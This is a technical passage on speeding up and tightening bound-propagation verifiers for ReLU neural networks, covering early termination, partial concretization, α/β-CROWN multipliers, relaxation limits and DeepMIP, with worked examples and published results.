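The wider interval can still slow down the analysis. Suppose a later neuron computes 5.5 − x₉ − x₁₀. With x₉ in [0, 3], the first lower bound computed is 0.5, which shows that the neuron is stable, so the pass can stop there. If x₉ is in [0, 4] instead, the first lower bound is −0.5, and the pass has to go back to x₅ and x₆ to reach 0.5.

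Whether early stopping can also reduce precision depends on DeepPoly's domain invariant, which requires the recorded intervals to enclose everything the symbolic bounds allow. Under this invariant, concretizing at the inputs always gives a bound at least as tight as stopping earlier. Stopping early for stable neurons leaves every neuron's bounding lines unchanged, so the expression at the inputs and the final bound stay the same.

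Without the invariant, the best number may come from a hidden layer, and then the lost interval can matter. The following small network is not from the literature. It has two inputs, x in [−1, 2] and w in [−1, 1], and the neurons

- y = ReLU(x), recorded in [0, 2] with the lower line y ≥ x,
- v₁ = ReLU(w + 1) and v₂ = ReLU(w + 1), both in [0, 2],
- s = ReLU(3 − y) and t = ReLU(v₁ − v₂ + 3),
- the output s + t, whose true maximum is 6.

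The first concretization puts the pre-activation of t in [1, 5], so t is stable. When back-substitution continues to the inputs, w cancels and t is exactly 3. A verifier that finishes this pass and keeps the best bounds records s in [1, 3] and t = 3, which gives the output an upper bound of 6. If it stops the pass for t early, it gets an upper bound on the output of 8 by concretizing over s and t, and 7 by concretizing at the inputs, so its best bound is 7.

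### Dropping neurons during a pass

GPUPoly, the verifier by Müller and colleagues that runs DeepPoly on graphics processors, has used early termination since 2021. It goes through the network as follows:

1. Run interval arithmetic forward through the whole network, so that every neuron has a first interval.
2. At the next ReLU layer, pick out the neurons whose intervals still contain zero in their interior. Copy their rows of coefficients into a smaller matrix and note where each row came from.
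3. Back-substitute the smaller matrix. Concretize at regular points along the way and remove the rows of neurons that have become stable.
4. Write the resulting intervals back to the right neurons, and run interval arithmetic forward again to tighten the intervals of later layers.
5. Repeat from step 2 for the next ReLU layer.

Step 4 helps later layers because a tighter interval in one layer can show that a neuron further on is stable before its own pass begins. In the worst case, no neuron drops out, and GPUPoly does all the work of the original algorithm plus some checks, which take negligible time compared with the matrix products.

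Müller and colleagues state that this guarantees the same result as DeepPoly because each ReLU still gets its best possible lines before any later layer uses them. This argument applies to verifiers that respect the invariant, but not to the last example above. They report the same number of proofs for both verifiers on six networks, with 500 test images each.

The GPUPoly paper does not report a run without early termination, but its runtimes give an idea of how much early termination contributes. The paper tests a ResNet18 trained in two ways. PGD trains the network on the strongest attacks a search can find, while DiffAI penalizes loose provable bounds and so leaves few neurons unstable. GPUPoly's median time per image was 397 seconds on the PGD network and 16.9 milliseconds on the DiffAI one, although the DiffAI test used a much larger perturbation (8/255 instead of 1/500). For a smaller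 residual network, the medians were 11.7 seconds with PGD training and 4.03 milliseconds with DiffAI.

GPUPoly's speedup over DeepPoly on a CPU was also larger for DiffAI networks. By the published medians, GPUPoly was roughly 900 to 1,900 times faster on three normally trained networks and 22,000 to 68,000 times faster on three DiffAI networks. The GPU helps with both groups, so early termination probably explains much of the difference between them.

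On robustly trained networks, verification finishes almost immediately for most images, but early termination fails for a few, and those take orders of magnitude longer. Median runtimes do not reflect these slow cases.

### A sharper test for stability

Concretizing over a hidden layer's box can miss stable neurons, because the box ignores correlations. Kouvaros and colleagues published a stronger test in 2025 as part of dynamic back-substitution. Before any backward pass, a cheaper forward pass gives every neuron a lower and an upper expression in the inputs. The backward pass for a layer then does the following at each earlier layer it reaches:

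1. Insert the stored input expressions into the current expressions and concretize the result over the input region.
2. Remove the row of every neuron that this number proves stable.
3. Substitute the remaining rows back by one layer.

The first step, called fast propagation, goes straight to the inputs and skips the layers in between. Suppose a neuron in the example network computes 3.5 − x₅ − x₆. The intervals of x₅ and x₆ give it a lower bound of −0.5. The stored upper expressions for x₅ and x₆ add up to x₁ + 2, so fast propagation gives 3.5 − (x₁ + 2), which is at least 0.5. Because this bound is positive, the neuron is stable, and its pass ends before the first substitution.

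Fast propagation typically gives looser bounds than a full pass, because the lines in each stored expression are chosen separately. The same effect raised the bound on x₁₁ from 5.5 to 6 in an earlier section. The looser bounds do no harm here, since the verifier uses them only to test whether neurons are stable. Neurons that fail the test go on to ordinary back-substitution, so Kouvaros and colleagues claim no loss of precision.

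They also say their method is the first to use activation patterns (which ReLUs are active or inactive) to speed up this kind of bound propagation. But GPUPoly already removed stable neurons partway through a pass, so the newer parts of their method are the sharper test and the rule for deciding when to run it.

The rule is needed because fast propagation is itself a matrix product. Let the layers have sizes s₀ (the inputs), s₁, s₂ and so on. If the pass started at layer i and has reached layer j, the test costs about sᵢ·sⱼ·s₀ multiplications. Removing one neuron saves

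sⱼ·sⱼ₋₁ + … + s₁·s₀

multiplications. To estimate how many neurons would drop out, the verifier concretizes over the recorded intervals of layer j, which costs almost nothing, and counts how many neurons this already proves stable. It then compares the expected savings with the cost of the test. The count is only an estimate, because a recorded interval can sometimes be tighter than the stored expression, as for x₁₁.

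Whether the test saves time depends heavily on the number of inputs. Suppose all hidden layers have 1,000 neurons and the pass has reached the tenth. If the input region has a single dimension, such as the brightness of an image, the test takes a million multiplications and each removed neuron saves nine million, so the test saves time if it finds even one stable neuron. If all 3,072 values of a small colour image can vary independently, the test takes about three billion multiplications and must remove at least 255 neurons to save time.

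The experiments therefore use perturbations with few dimensions. They test three networks on brightness changes and a fourth on bias fields, which change brightness smoothly across an image. TinyYOLO is a small network for object detection, and ResNet34 is a deeper version of ResNet18. The table gives the change in runtime compared with standard back-substitution.

| Network | Size of perturbation | Dynamic, with the rule | Dynamic, testing at every step |
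|---|---|---|---|
| TinyYOLO | 10⁻³ | −4% | not tested |
| TinyYOLO | 10⁻⁴ | −51% | not tested |
| TinyYOLO | 10⁻⁶ | −1% | not tested |
| ResNet18 | 10⁻² | −2% | +4% |
| ResNet18 | 10⁻⁵ | −39% | −5% |
| ResNet34 | 10⁻⁵ | −35% | +1% |
| Bias-field network | 10⁻² | +18% | +10% |

On TinyYOLO, the gains are largest at intermediate perturbations. When the perturbation is large, few neurons are stable, so most of the tests are wasted. When it is tiny, the forward pass alone probably finds most of the stable neurons. The two ResNets are deeper, and the forward pass gives looser bounds on them. On these networks, the method still saves more than a third of the time at the smallest perturbation tested.

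Kouvaros and colleagues also built the method into Venus, a complete verifier that repeatedly computes bounds as it splits the problem into cases. On ResNet18 with the smallest perturbation, total runtime fell by about a quarter. The gain was smaller on harder settings, partly because queries that time out take the same time with either method.

### Skipping stable neurons before the pass

The hidden passes take even more time in many current verifiers than they did in DeepPoly. α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes the lower slopes by gradient descent, repeats the passes at every iteration. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition.

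Luna is an implementation of α-CROWN in C++. It starts with interval arithmetic and then runs backward passes only for the neurons that still look unstable. It skips a layer completely in three cases:

- The layer takes its values directly from the inputs through one weighted sum, so interval arithmetic is exact.
- Interval arithmetic has already shown that every neuron in the layer is stable.
- All the operations before the layer carry a mark saying that interval arithmetic suffices for them, for example because they are all affine.

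The example given for the third case does not always preserve precision. If there were no ReLU between the first two layers of the example network, the second layer would compute x₃ + x₄, which interval arithmetic bounds by [−4, 4] instead of [−2, 2]. The proofs would remain sound, but a ReLU after this sum would get looser lines. The usual design, in which an activation follows each weighted sum, avoids the problem.

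LeCates and Wu justify the other skips on the grounds that a stable neuron's interval bounds are already as tight as those CROWN would produce. This is true of the neuron's relaxation, but its interval can be wider than CROWN's. For x₇, interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] and CROWN gives [0, 3].

Luna sorts the neurons once, before the backward passes, and its description mentions no further check during a pass. It therefore saves less work than GPUPoly when interval arithmetic gives loose bounds. In deep, normally trained networks, interval arithmetic tends to mark nearly every neuron in the later layers as unstable, so almost all of them need a full pass.

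The published experiments compare Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, with 20 iterations of α-CROWN each. On a graphics processor, Luna was about 1.5 to 4 times faster. On a CPU, its average bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. These figures are for the complete tools, so they do not measure how much time the skipped passes save. Some of the speedup comes from Luna starting in about 0.5 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA, which accounts for most of the difference on the smallest benchmarks.

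### Leaving out the hidden passes

CROWN-IBP, from 2019, computes all its hidden-layer intervals with interval arithmetic, so it back-substitutes only from the output. For a network with L layers of n neurons and m outputs, this reduces the number of multiplications from about L²n³ to Ln²m. The number now grows linearly with depth, and with 10 classes the whole analysis takes about 10 times as much computation as running the network.

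The single pass also suits convolutional networks. It starts from the few rows of the output layer, so standard library routines for transposed convolution can propagate those rows backward without expanding the convolution into a large matrix.

CROWN-IBP saves time but loses precision because it uses interval arithmetic for unstable neurons too, and the wider intervals give those neurons looser linear bounds. Müller and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with GPUPoly on the same images. In the table, "candidates" are the images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation.

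| Network | Training | Candidates | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly | Median time, CROWN-IBP | Median time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | normal | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 | 0.13 ms | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | DiffAI | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 | 0.22 ms | 0.54 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | CROWN-IBP | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 | 0.19 ms | 2.92 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | PGD | 823 | 0 | 648 | 60 s | 397 s |
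| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | DiffAI | 372 | 138 | 268 | 26 s | 0.017 s |

How much precision is lost depends on how the network was trained. CROWN-IBP verified no images on networks not trained for provable bounds. On the network trained with CROWN-IBP, full passes verified only six more images than CROWN-IBP did. The times in the last two rows are not a fair comparison, because Müller and colleagues had to write their own, less optimized version of CROWN-IBP for residual networks.

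These results fit the purpose of CROWN-IBP, which was designed for training. During training, the verifier has to bound every example at every step, and the network can adapt to the bounds it gets. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached a verified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.19% for the best model its developers trained with interval arithmetic alone. For verification, it is now used mostly as a fast option. Luna, for example, offers it alongside the full analysis and describes it as less precise.

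### Jumping over several layers

Zhong, Ta and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2021. Their verifier, BBPoly, divides the network into blocks of, for example, three affine layers. After analysing a block, it stores the last layer's symbolic bounds in terms of the block's first layer. Later passes use this summary to cross the block in one step, and BBPoly keeps the tightest bound from the layers where it stops.

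On its own, this only reduces the running time by a constant factor. BBPoly can therefore also stop a back-substitution pass after a fixed number of steps, counting a jump over a block as one step. The total running time then grows linearly with network depth instead of quadratically.

Zhong, Ta and colleagues demonstrate the jumps on the same example network, but with a lower slope of 1 for x₅ and x₆. Their summary of the first block contains

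x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2 and x₈ ≤ −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.

Inserting these into x₇ + 0.5x₈ + 2, the expression for the upper bound on x₁₁, gives 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 4.5. Its maximum is 6, while substituting layer by layer gives 5.5. The extra 0.5 is expression loss, because the pass reaches the inputs. As with the stored expressions earlier, this loss occurs because the summary uses different lines of x₆ for x₇ and x₈. If the step limit stops a pass at a hidden layer, there is also some domain loss.

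The next table gives the number of images proved out of 100, with the average time per image in brackets. BBPoly used blocks of three layers and no step limit. In the last column, each summary refers directly to the inputs, which makes the jumps longer.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | BBPoly, block summaries | BBPoly, input summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of up to 200 neurons | 0.005 | 92 (3.3 s) | 74 (2.8 s) | 66 (2.6 s) |
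| MNIST, 9 layers of up to 200 neurons | 0.01 | 67 (3.6 s) | 18 (3.2 s) | 12 (3.1 s) |
| MNIST, 6 layers of up to 500 neurons | 0.01 | 98 (7.4 s) | 97 (5.5 s) | 97 (5.5 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.16 | 28 (149 s) | 10 (85 s) | 6 (83 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 24 (91 s) | 21 (42 s) | 21 (38 s) |

On the nine-layer network at ε = 0.01, BBPoly saves about a tenth of the time but loses almost three quarters of the proofs. With five layers per block instead of three, it proves 37 images instead of 18 and is slightly faster. On the CIFAR-10 network, BBPoly halves the time and loses three proofs.

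The method helps most on very large networks. DeepPoly needed 41 hours for one image on the DiffAI-trained ResNet18, while BBPoly averaged 54 minutes with a limit of four steps and 16 minutes with input summaries. Both versions of BBPoly proved 29 of 46 candidates. The input summaries also cut peak memory from 20.6 GB to 11.4 GB on the one image for which Zhong, Ta and colleagues measured it.

They also tested the step limit without blocks, measuring the average width of DeepPoly's output intervals on eight networks as they raised the limit. Each additional step narrowed the intervals less than the one before. This supports stopping early when time is short, though a few proofs may succeed only with the last steps, which an average may not show.

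The 41 hours are for a version of DeepPoly without early termination. GPUPoly, running on a graphics processor and without block summaries, had a median of 16.9 milliseconds on a DiffAI-trained ResNet18 with the same ε. Block summaries would be more valuable on networks where many neurons stay unstable, since early termination saves little time there. But a summary loses precision only at the unstable neurons in its block, so summaries can lose the most precision on the networks where they would be most useful.

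## Can one part of an expression be concretized and the rest substituted?

Yes, and the resulting bound can be tighter than the bound from any single layer. An earlier section used the output v₁ − v₂ − y, where y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 2], and v₁ and v₂ both equal ReLU(w + 1) with w in [−1, 1]. With the lower line y ≥ x, concretizing all three terms gives an upper bound of 2, and substituting all three gives 1. Concretizing only y and substituting v₁ and v₂ gives 0, the true maximum, because −y is at most 0 and v₁ and v₂ cancel.

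### Concretizing selected neurons

ReluVal, the 2018 verifier from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, decides separately for each neuron. It works forward through the network and stores a lower and an upper expression in the inputs for every neuron. At a ReLU it applies these rules:

- If the upper expression is never positive, both expressions become 0.
- If the lower expression is never negative, both pass through unchanged.
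- Otherwise the lower expression becomes 0. The upper expression stays if its own minimum is positive, and if not, ReluVal replaces it with its maximum.

The last rule can concretize one of a neuron's bounds and keep the other as an expression. Suppose a pre-activation lies between x − 1 and x + 2, with x in [−1, 1]. The lower expression can reach −2, so the rule replaces it with 0. The upper expression is always at least 1, so it remains x + 2.

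When all neurons are stable, ReluVal loses no precision. In its introductory example, a small network steers an aircraft using the distance d to an intruder, in [4, 6], and the angle of approach a, in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2d + 3a and d + a, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by [0, 22]. Both neurons are always positive, so ReluVal keeps their expressions and obtains d + 2a, which lies in [6, 16]. This proves that the steering angle stays below 20, as required.

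At an unstable neuron, however, ReluVal may permanently discard an expression. In the example network with inputs x₁ and x₂, it replaces both x₅ and x₆ with [0, 2], and no later expression contains the inputs. The output bounds are then [1, 7] for x₁₁ and [0, 2] for x₁₂, so the lower bound on x₁₁ − x₁₂ is −1.

Back-substitution starts from the same −1 but keeps the expression, so x₁₀ can cancel one step later. Evaluating an expression does harm only if the verifier then discards it, because its terms can no longer cancel.

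ReluVal's symbolic intervals reportedly reduced the error of the output bounds by 85.67% compared with interval arithmetic. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes its successor, Neurify, which keeps more of the dependence on the inputs by replacing each unstable ReLU with two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). For the interval [−2, 2], a concretized upper bound can be 2 too high, while the upper line is at most 1 too high. On average, the lines removed 59.64% more of the error than ReluVal's method.

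Neither ReluVal nor Neurify always gives tighter bounds. ReluVal concretizes x₅ and x₆ and bounds x₇ by [0, 4], which has the better lower bound. Neurify keeps them symbolic and gets [−1, 3], which has the better upper bound.

### Splitting a single neuron

A verifier can also concretize only part of one neuron. For an unstable neuron y = ReLU(x), it knows two lower bounds. The interval gives y ≥ 0, and the symbolic bound is y ≥ x. Multiplying the first by 1 − α and the second by α, for some α between 0 and 1, and adding them gives

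y ≥ αx.

In the lower line of the ReLU relaxation, y ≥ αx, the slope α is also the share of the neuron y = ReLU(x) that the verifier substitutes. If an upper bound contains −y, we can write that term as −(1 − α)y − αy. The verifier concretizes the first part, which is at most 0, and substitutes the second, which is at most −αx. It therefore concretizes the whole neuron when α = 0 and substitutes the whole neuron when α = 1.

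Sometimes only a mixture of concretization and substitution gives the exact bound. Let x lie in [−1, 2] and let y = ReLU(x). The true maximum of −y + 0.5x is 0, because the expression equals −0.5x for positive x and 0.5x for negative x.

| α | Expression after the ReLU step | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5x | 0.5 |

Keeping the better of the two extreme choices gives a bound of 0.5, and averaging their bounds gives 0.75. The mixture does better because it combines the expressions before the verifier concretizes them. The expressions 0.5x and −0.5x are largest at different inputs, x = 2 and x = −1, but their average is 0 everywhere, so its bound is 0. DeepPoly's area rule would choose α = 1 here and miss the exact bound.

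An expression like this arises when x reaches the output by a second route. A skip connection, which carries a value past one or more layers, can add 0.5x directly to the output. A stable neuron has the same effect. For example, s = ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1 on this interval, so −y + 0.5s − 0.5 simplifies to the same expression.

When y has a positive coefficient in an upper bound, it can be replaced by the constant u or by the sloped upper line. The sloped line is never above u while x stays in its interval, so using the constant for part of y can help only if a later substitution allows values of x outside that interval.

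### Searching for the slopes

A network can have thousands of unstable neurons, and the best slope for each depends on the others. In 2020, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proposed searching for all the slopes together by gradient descent, a method now called α-CROWN:

1. Start with slopes from a simple rule, run back-substitution and concretize the result.
2. Compute how the number would change with each slope.
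3. Move every slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and set any slope that leaves [0, 1] to the nearer end.
4. Repeat until the property is proved or the allowed number of steps runs out.

For −y + 0.5x, the expression after the ReLU step is (0.5 − α)x. When the slope α is 1, the expression has its maximum of 0.5 at x = −1, and this bound decreases at the same rate as α. With a step size of 0.25, the first step lowers α to 0.75 and the bound to 0.25. The second lowers α to 0.5 and the bound to 0, which is exact. The verifier could have stopped earlier, since every slope in [0, 1] gives a valid bound.

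If the recorded intervals stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program in which each unstable ReLU has both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The gradient search uses one lower line per neuron, so it can find the best mixture of the two without the exponentially many combinations that keeping both would create. Xu and colleagues report that the search is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program.

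The search can give a tighter bound than that program because the slopes also affect the intervals of hidden neurons, and tighter intervals give tighter upper lines in the next pass. A linear program must treat the intervals as constants, since making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In a published example, the program's bound is far tighter than CROWN's initial bound, but α-CROWN's bound becomes tighter than the program's after some iterations. A new program built on the improved intervals then gives a bound only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's. However, optimizing the intervals makes the search non-convex, so gradient descent may miss the best slopes.

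Other activation functions need a different family of lines. Kern and colleagues (2026) choose any slope m and calculate the offset that makes the line valid. For an upper line on an activation function f, the offset is the maximum of f(x) − mx over the neuron's interval. A slope of 0 gives a horizontal line at the maximum of f over that interval, which again concretizes the neuron.

If the offset has no closed form, the SLiR method first encloses the function between piecewise linear curves. It does this once, before the search, so each new slope needs only a small calculation and still gives a sound bound. SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. It handles activation functions with one input in 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN.

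### Constraints from a case split

Back-substituting to the inputs loses the constraint that a case split adds. In the case x₄ ≥ 0 of the example network, where x₆ equals x₄, the upper bound on −x₆ is 0 when concretized at the hidden layer but 2 when back-substituted to the inputs. BernBRS keeps the hidden layer's bound in such cases.

Optimizing α does not help, since the neuron is now exactly linear and has no slope to choose. Xu and colleagues prove that a search using only these bounds can remain undecided after splitting every neuron. Their verifier therefore calls a linear programming solver when this happens.

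Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the constraint to the expression instead. Since x₄ ≥ 0 in this case, adding βx₄ to an upper bound cannot make it invalid for any β ≥ 0:

−x₆ = −x₄ ≤ (β − 1)x₄ = (β − 1)(x₁ − x₂).

The maximum over the input box is 2|β − 1|. With β = 0 it is 2, as in ordinary back-substitution. With β = 1 the variable x₄ disappears and the bound is 0, as if the verifier had concretized x₄ at the lower end of its interval. Increasing β beyond 1 loosens the bound.

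Unlike α, the multiplier β can exceed 1. The constraint can also tighten an expression that does not contain x₄. Suppose back-substitution gives x₂ − 0.5x₁, which has an upper bound of 1.5 over the input box. Adding β(x₁ − x₂) with β = 1 gives 0.5x₁, which lowers the bound to 0.5. This bound is exact for the case x₄ ≥ 0, because x₁ = x₂ = 1 satisfies the constraint and attains 0.5.

β-CROWN has one multiplier per split neuron and adds it to the neuron's coefficient during the backward pass. For an upper bound, it adds β if the case is x ≥ 0 and subtracts it if the case is x < 0. The cost of a pass grows with network size in the same way as CROWN's. The verifier optimizes all the α and β values by gradient descent, and it can stop at any time with a valid bound.

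We can also use multipliers to detect contradictory cases. Suppose one split requires x₁ ≥ 0 and another requires x₁ + 0.5 < 0. Adding βx₁ − β(x₁ + 0.5) to any upper bound lowers it by 0.5β. Increasing β therefore lowers the bound without limit, which shows that no input satisfies both constraints. This is why a search with β-CROWN doesn't need a separate linear programming solver to be complete.

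The table compares the α-only verifier from *Fast and Complete* with β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks. Each network has 100 properties, with a one-hour limit per property. Both methods use versions of the BaBSR rule to choose which neurons to split.

| Network | Average time, α only | Timeouts | Average time, α and β | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 695 s | 17% | 226 s | 6% |
| Wide | 496 s | 9% | 118 s | 3% |
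| Deep | 106 s | 1% | 6 s | 0% |

The multipliers probably explain much of the improvement, but this is not a controlled test because the two programs also differ in other ways. The figures for the α-only program also come from its own developers.

Optimizing the hidden intervals as well can require many variables, because each hidden neuron has its own bounds and the best slopes for one bound may be poor for another. With L layers of d neurons, Wang and colleagues put the total number of slopes on the order of L²d². They reduce this to L²d by having all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes for their intermediate bounds. For 20 layers of 1,000 neurons, this cuts the number of variables from roughly 400 million to 400,000.

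### A multiplier for every interval

The same method works for any recorded interval, whether or not it comes from a split. If v lies in [l, u], then u − v and v − l are never negative. The verifier can therefore add

λ(u − v) + μ(v − l), with λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0,

to any upper bound and continue with back-substitution. For a lower bound, it subtracts these terms.

Suppose the expression contains 3v. With λ = 3, the v terms cancel and leave 3u, so the verifier has concretized v. With λ = 0, it substitutes all of 3v. With λ = 1, the term becomes 2v + u, so the verifier concretizes a third of it and substitutes the rest. For a negative coefficient, μ plays the same role.

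Concretizing at a hidden layer is the special case in which the multipliers cancel every coefficient in that layer. The best multipliers therefore give a bound at least as tight as the tightest bound from concretizing at any single layer. In the opening example, the verifier sets μ = 1 for y and leaves v₁ and v₂ unchanged.

By linear programming duality, the best multipliers give a bound equal to the optimum of the linear program constrained by both the symbolic bounds and the intervals. Wang and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks with splits, if the slopes are also optimal and the intervals used to build the lines stay fixed. If the intervals already follow from the symbolic bounds, as DeepPoly's invariant requires, the multipliers can all be 0.

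An unstable ReLU with an adjustable slope doesn't need extra multipliers for the interval on which its lines were built, because its upper line and two lower lines form a triangle in which every point already has x in [l, u] and y in [0, u]. Extra multipliers matter for split neurons and for other stable neurons whose recorded intervals are tighter than their symbolic bounds imply.

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, had already derived a version of this that needs no lines. They attach multipliers to the network's own equations. For −y + 0.5x with y = ReLU(x), the expression becomes

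−y + 0.5x + λ(y − ReLU(x)).

The added term is 0 for every input, so λ may have either sign. The verifier then treats x and y as independent and maximizes over each one's interval separately:

- The y terms are (λ − 1)y, with y in [0, 2].
- The x terms are 0.5x − λReLU(x), with x in [−1, 2].

With λ = 0, the maxima are 0 and 1, so the bound is 1, the same as concretizing y completely. With λ = 1, y disappears and both maxima are 0, which gives the exact bound. The verifier maximizes the function of x exactly, so there is no lower slope to choose. This one-variable problem is also easy to solve for other common activation functions.

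In a deep network, the verifier uses the multipliers to pass part of each coefficient back to the previous layer and concretizes the rest. The final bound is the sum of the contributions from all layers. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound and that finding the best choice is a convex problem. For ReLU networks, this problem is equivalent to the dual of the linear program with three lines per unstable neuron.

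### The limit of relaxing neurons one at a time

Better multipliers cannot remove all of the error. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* proves that the linear program with triangle relaxations and the dual of the original, non-convex problem have the same optimum. For ReLU networks with given intervals, no method that relaxes each activation separately can produce a tighter bound than this optimum.

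In the example network, the assignment from an earlier section that gives x₁₁ = 5.5 also satisfies both lower lines of every ReLU, so no choice of slopes or interval multipliers can lower the bound to the true maximum of 5. Likewise, the upper bound on x₇ stays at 3 instead of the true maximum of 2, because the assignment x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₅ = x₆ = 1.5 lies inside both triangles.

The paper tests how much this matters in practice by solving these linear programs exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 CPU-years. It uses the solutions to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label. The exact solutions gave only slightly better lower bounds than a fast existing method. The smallest perturbations found by an attack were 1.5 to 5 times larger than those bounds. Some of that gap may come from the attack missing smaller perturbations, so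 it doesn't measure the error of the bounds alone.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues get past this limit by relaxing the ReLU together with the weighted sum before it. Take x₅ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Since x₁ is at most 1, the sum is at most x₂ + 1, and x₂ + 1 is never negative, so

x₅ ≤ x₂ + 1.

This inequality concretizes one term of the sum inside the ReLU and keeps the other. In the same way, x₆ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two inequalities gives x₇ ≤ 2, which is exact. With the upper line for x₈'s ReLU unchanged, they also bound x₁₁:

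1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆ + 2 ≤ 1.5(x₂ + 1) + 0.5(1 − x₂) + 2 = x₂ + 4,

which is at most 5, the true maximum.

The verifier has to choose the right terms to keep. Using x₅ ≤ x₁ + 1 instead, which is also valid, would give an upper bound of 6 on x₁₁. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find the most violated one at a given point in linear time. Their FastC2V algorithm uses this to improve the upper bounds step by step. For x₇, it could proceed as follows:

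1. The usual upper lines give x₁ + 2, which reaches 3 at the input (1, 1). The line for x₆ has the value 1 there, but 1 − x₂ is 0, so the verifier replaces the line with 1 − x₂.
2. The new expression is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 2, which reaches 3 at (1, −1). There the line for x₅ is 1 and x₂ + 1 is 0, so the verifier replaces this line too.
3. The expression is now the constant 2.

The first replacement alone does not improve the bound. In experiments, FastC2V still verified more images than exact optimization over the triangles. A second algorithm, OptC2V, adds the inequalities to a linear program and gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

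Case splits also overcome the limit, because a split ReLU is exactly linear in each case. After splitting on x₃ and x₄, x₇ is at most 2 in all four cases. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with splits against OptC2V on 1,000 images per network. The table gives the percentage of images verified, with the average time per image in brackets. The last column gives an upper bound on this percentage, obtained by attacking each image.

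| Network | CROWN/DeepPoly | OptC2V | β-CROWN with splits | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 16.0 (0.7 s) | 42.9 (137 s) | 69.9 (102 s) | 84.2 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 25.9 (5.6 s) | 52.8 (3,451 s) | 73.5 (95 s) | 91.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 (3 s) | 43.6 (55 s) | 72.7 (7 s) | 73.2 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 71.1 (21 s) | 77.1 (102 s) | 79.3 (3.1 s) | 80.4 |
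| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9 (4 s) | 39.8 (105 s) | 46.3 (6.8 s) | 48.1 |

On these networks, computing quick bounds for many cases worked better than computing one stronger relaxation. For the first two networks, however, β-CROWN also took some hidden-layer intervals from an exact solver, which used 80% of the time budget, so not all of the gain came from the multipliers and splits.

The two approaches can work together. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which allows a multiplier for any linear constraint, including one that connects neurons in different layers. GCP-CROWN gets these constraints from an integer programming solver that runs in parallel with β-CROWN's case search. On the oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many properties as the winner of VNN-COMP 2021, which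 used β-CROWN.

Recent papers apply the same construction to other kinds of constraint. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) optimizes slopes together with multipliers for constraints on groups of neurons. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) compares two executions of a network and adds multipliers for constraints on the differences between their neurons.

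## Can the expression be tightened, or the domain made more exact?

Verifiers can tighten the expression or make the domain more exact, but both require more computation per bound. DeepMIP, which Zelazny and colleagues proposed in 2022, tightens the expression by measuring how far a sum of ReLU lines stays above the true function and subtracting that distance. Other methods make the domain more exact by adding linear constraints to a box, or by cutting the input region along slanted boundaries instead of axis-parallel ones.

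### Subtracting the gap

In the example network, adding two ReLU lines gave the upper bound x₁ + 2, which is detached because it exceeds x₇ by at least 1 for every input. Subtracting 1 gives x₁ + 1, which is still a valid upper bound, and its maximum of 2 is the exact maximum of x₇.

DeepMIP applies this after every ReLU step of back-substitution. Let S be the sum of ReLUs before the step and U the expression after it. Then

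max S ≤ max U − min(U − S).

Ordinary back-substitution uses only the fact that U − S is never negative. DeepMIP computes the minimum of U − S with a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimizes linear expressions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets one such variable, which is 0 if the neuron is inactive and 1 if it is active.

The solver searches over the box of the previous layer's post-activations, or over the inputs if the pass has reached the first hidden layer. Each problem therefore contains only one layer of ReLUs, which keeps it fairly easy. The problem must also include the weighted sum in front of the ReLUs, because if the solver varied x₃ and x₄ independently over their own box, it would find a gap of 0 at x₃ = x₄ = 2, where both lines touch their ReLUs.

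For x₁₁, the line for x₁₀ has no gap to subtract because it touches the ReLU at x₈ = 2. The lines for x₅ and x₆ then give x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4, which exceeds 1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆ + 2 by at least 0.5 everywhere. Subtracting 0.5 lowers the bound from 5.5 to 5, the true maximum. DeepMIP overcomes the limit on relaxing neurons one at a time because the gap depends on x₅ and x₆ together.

### An example with three inputs

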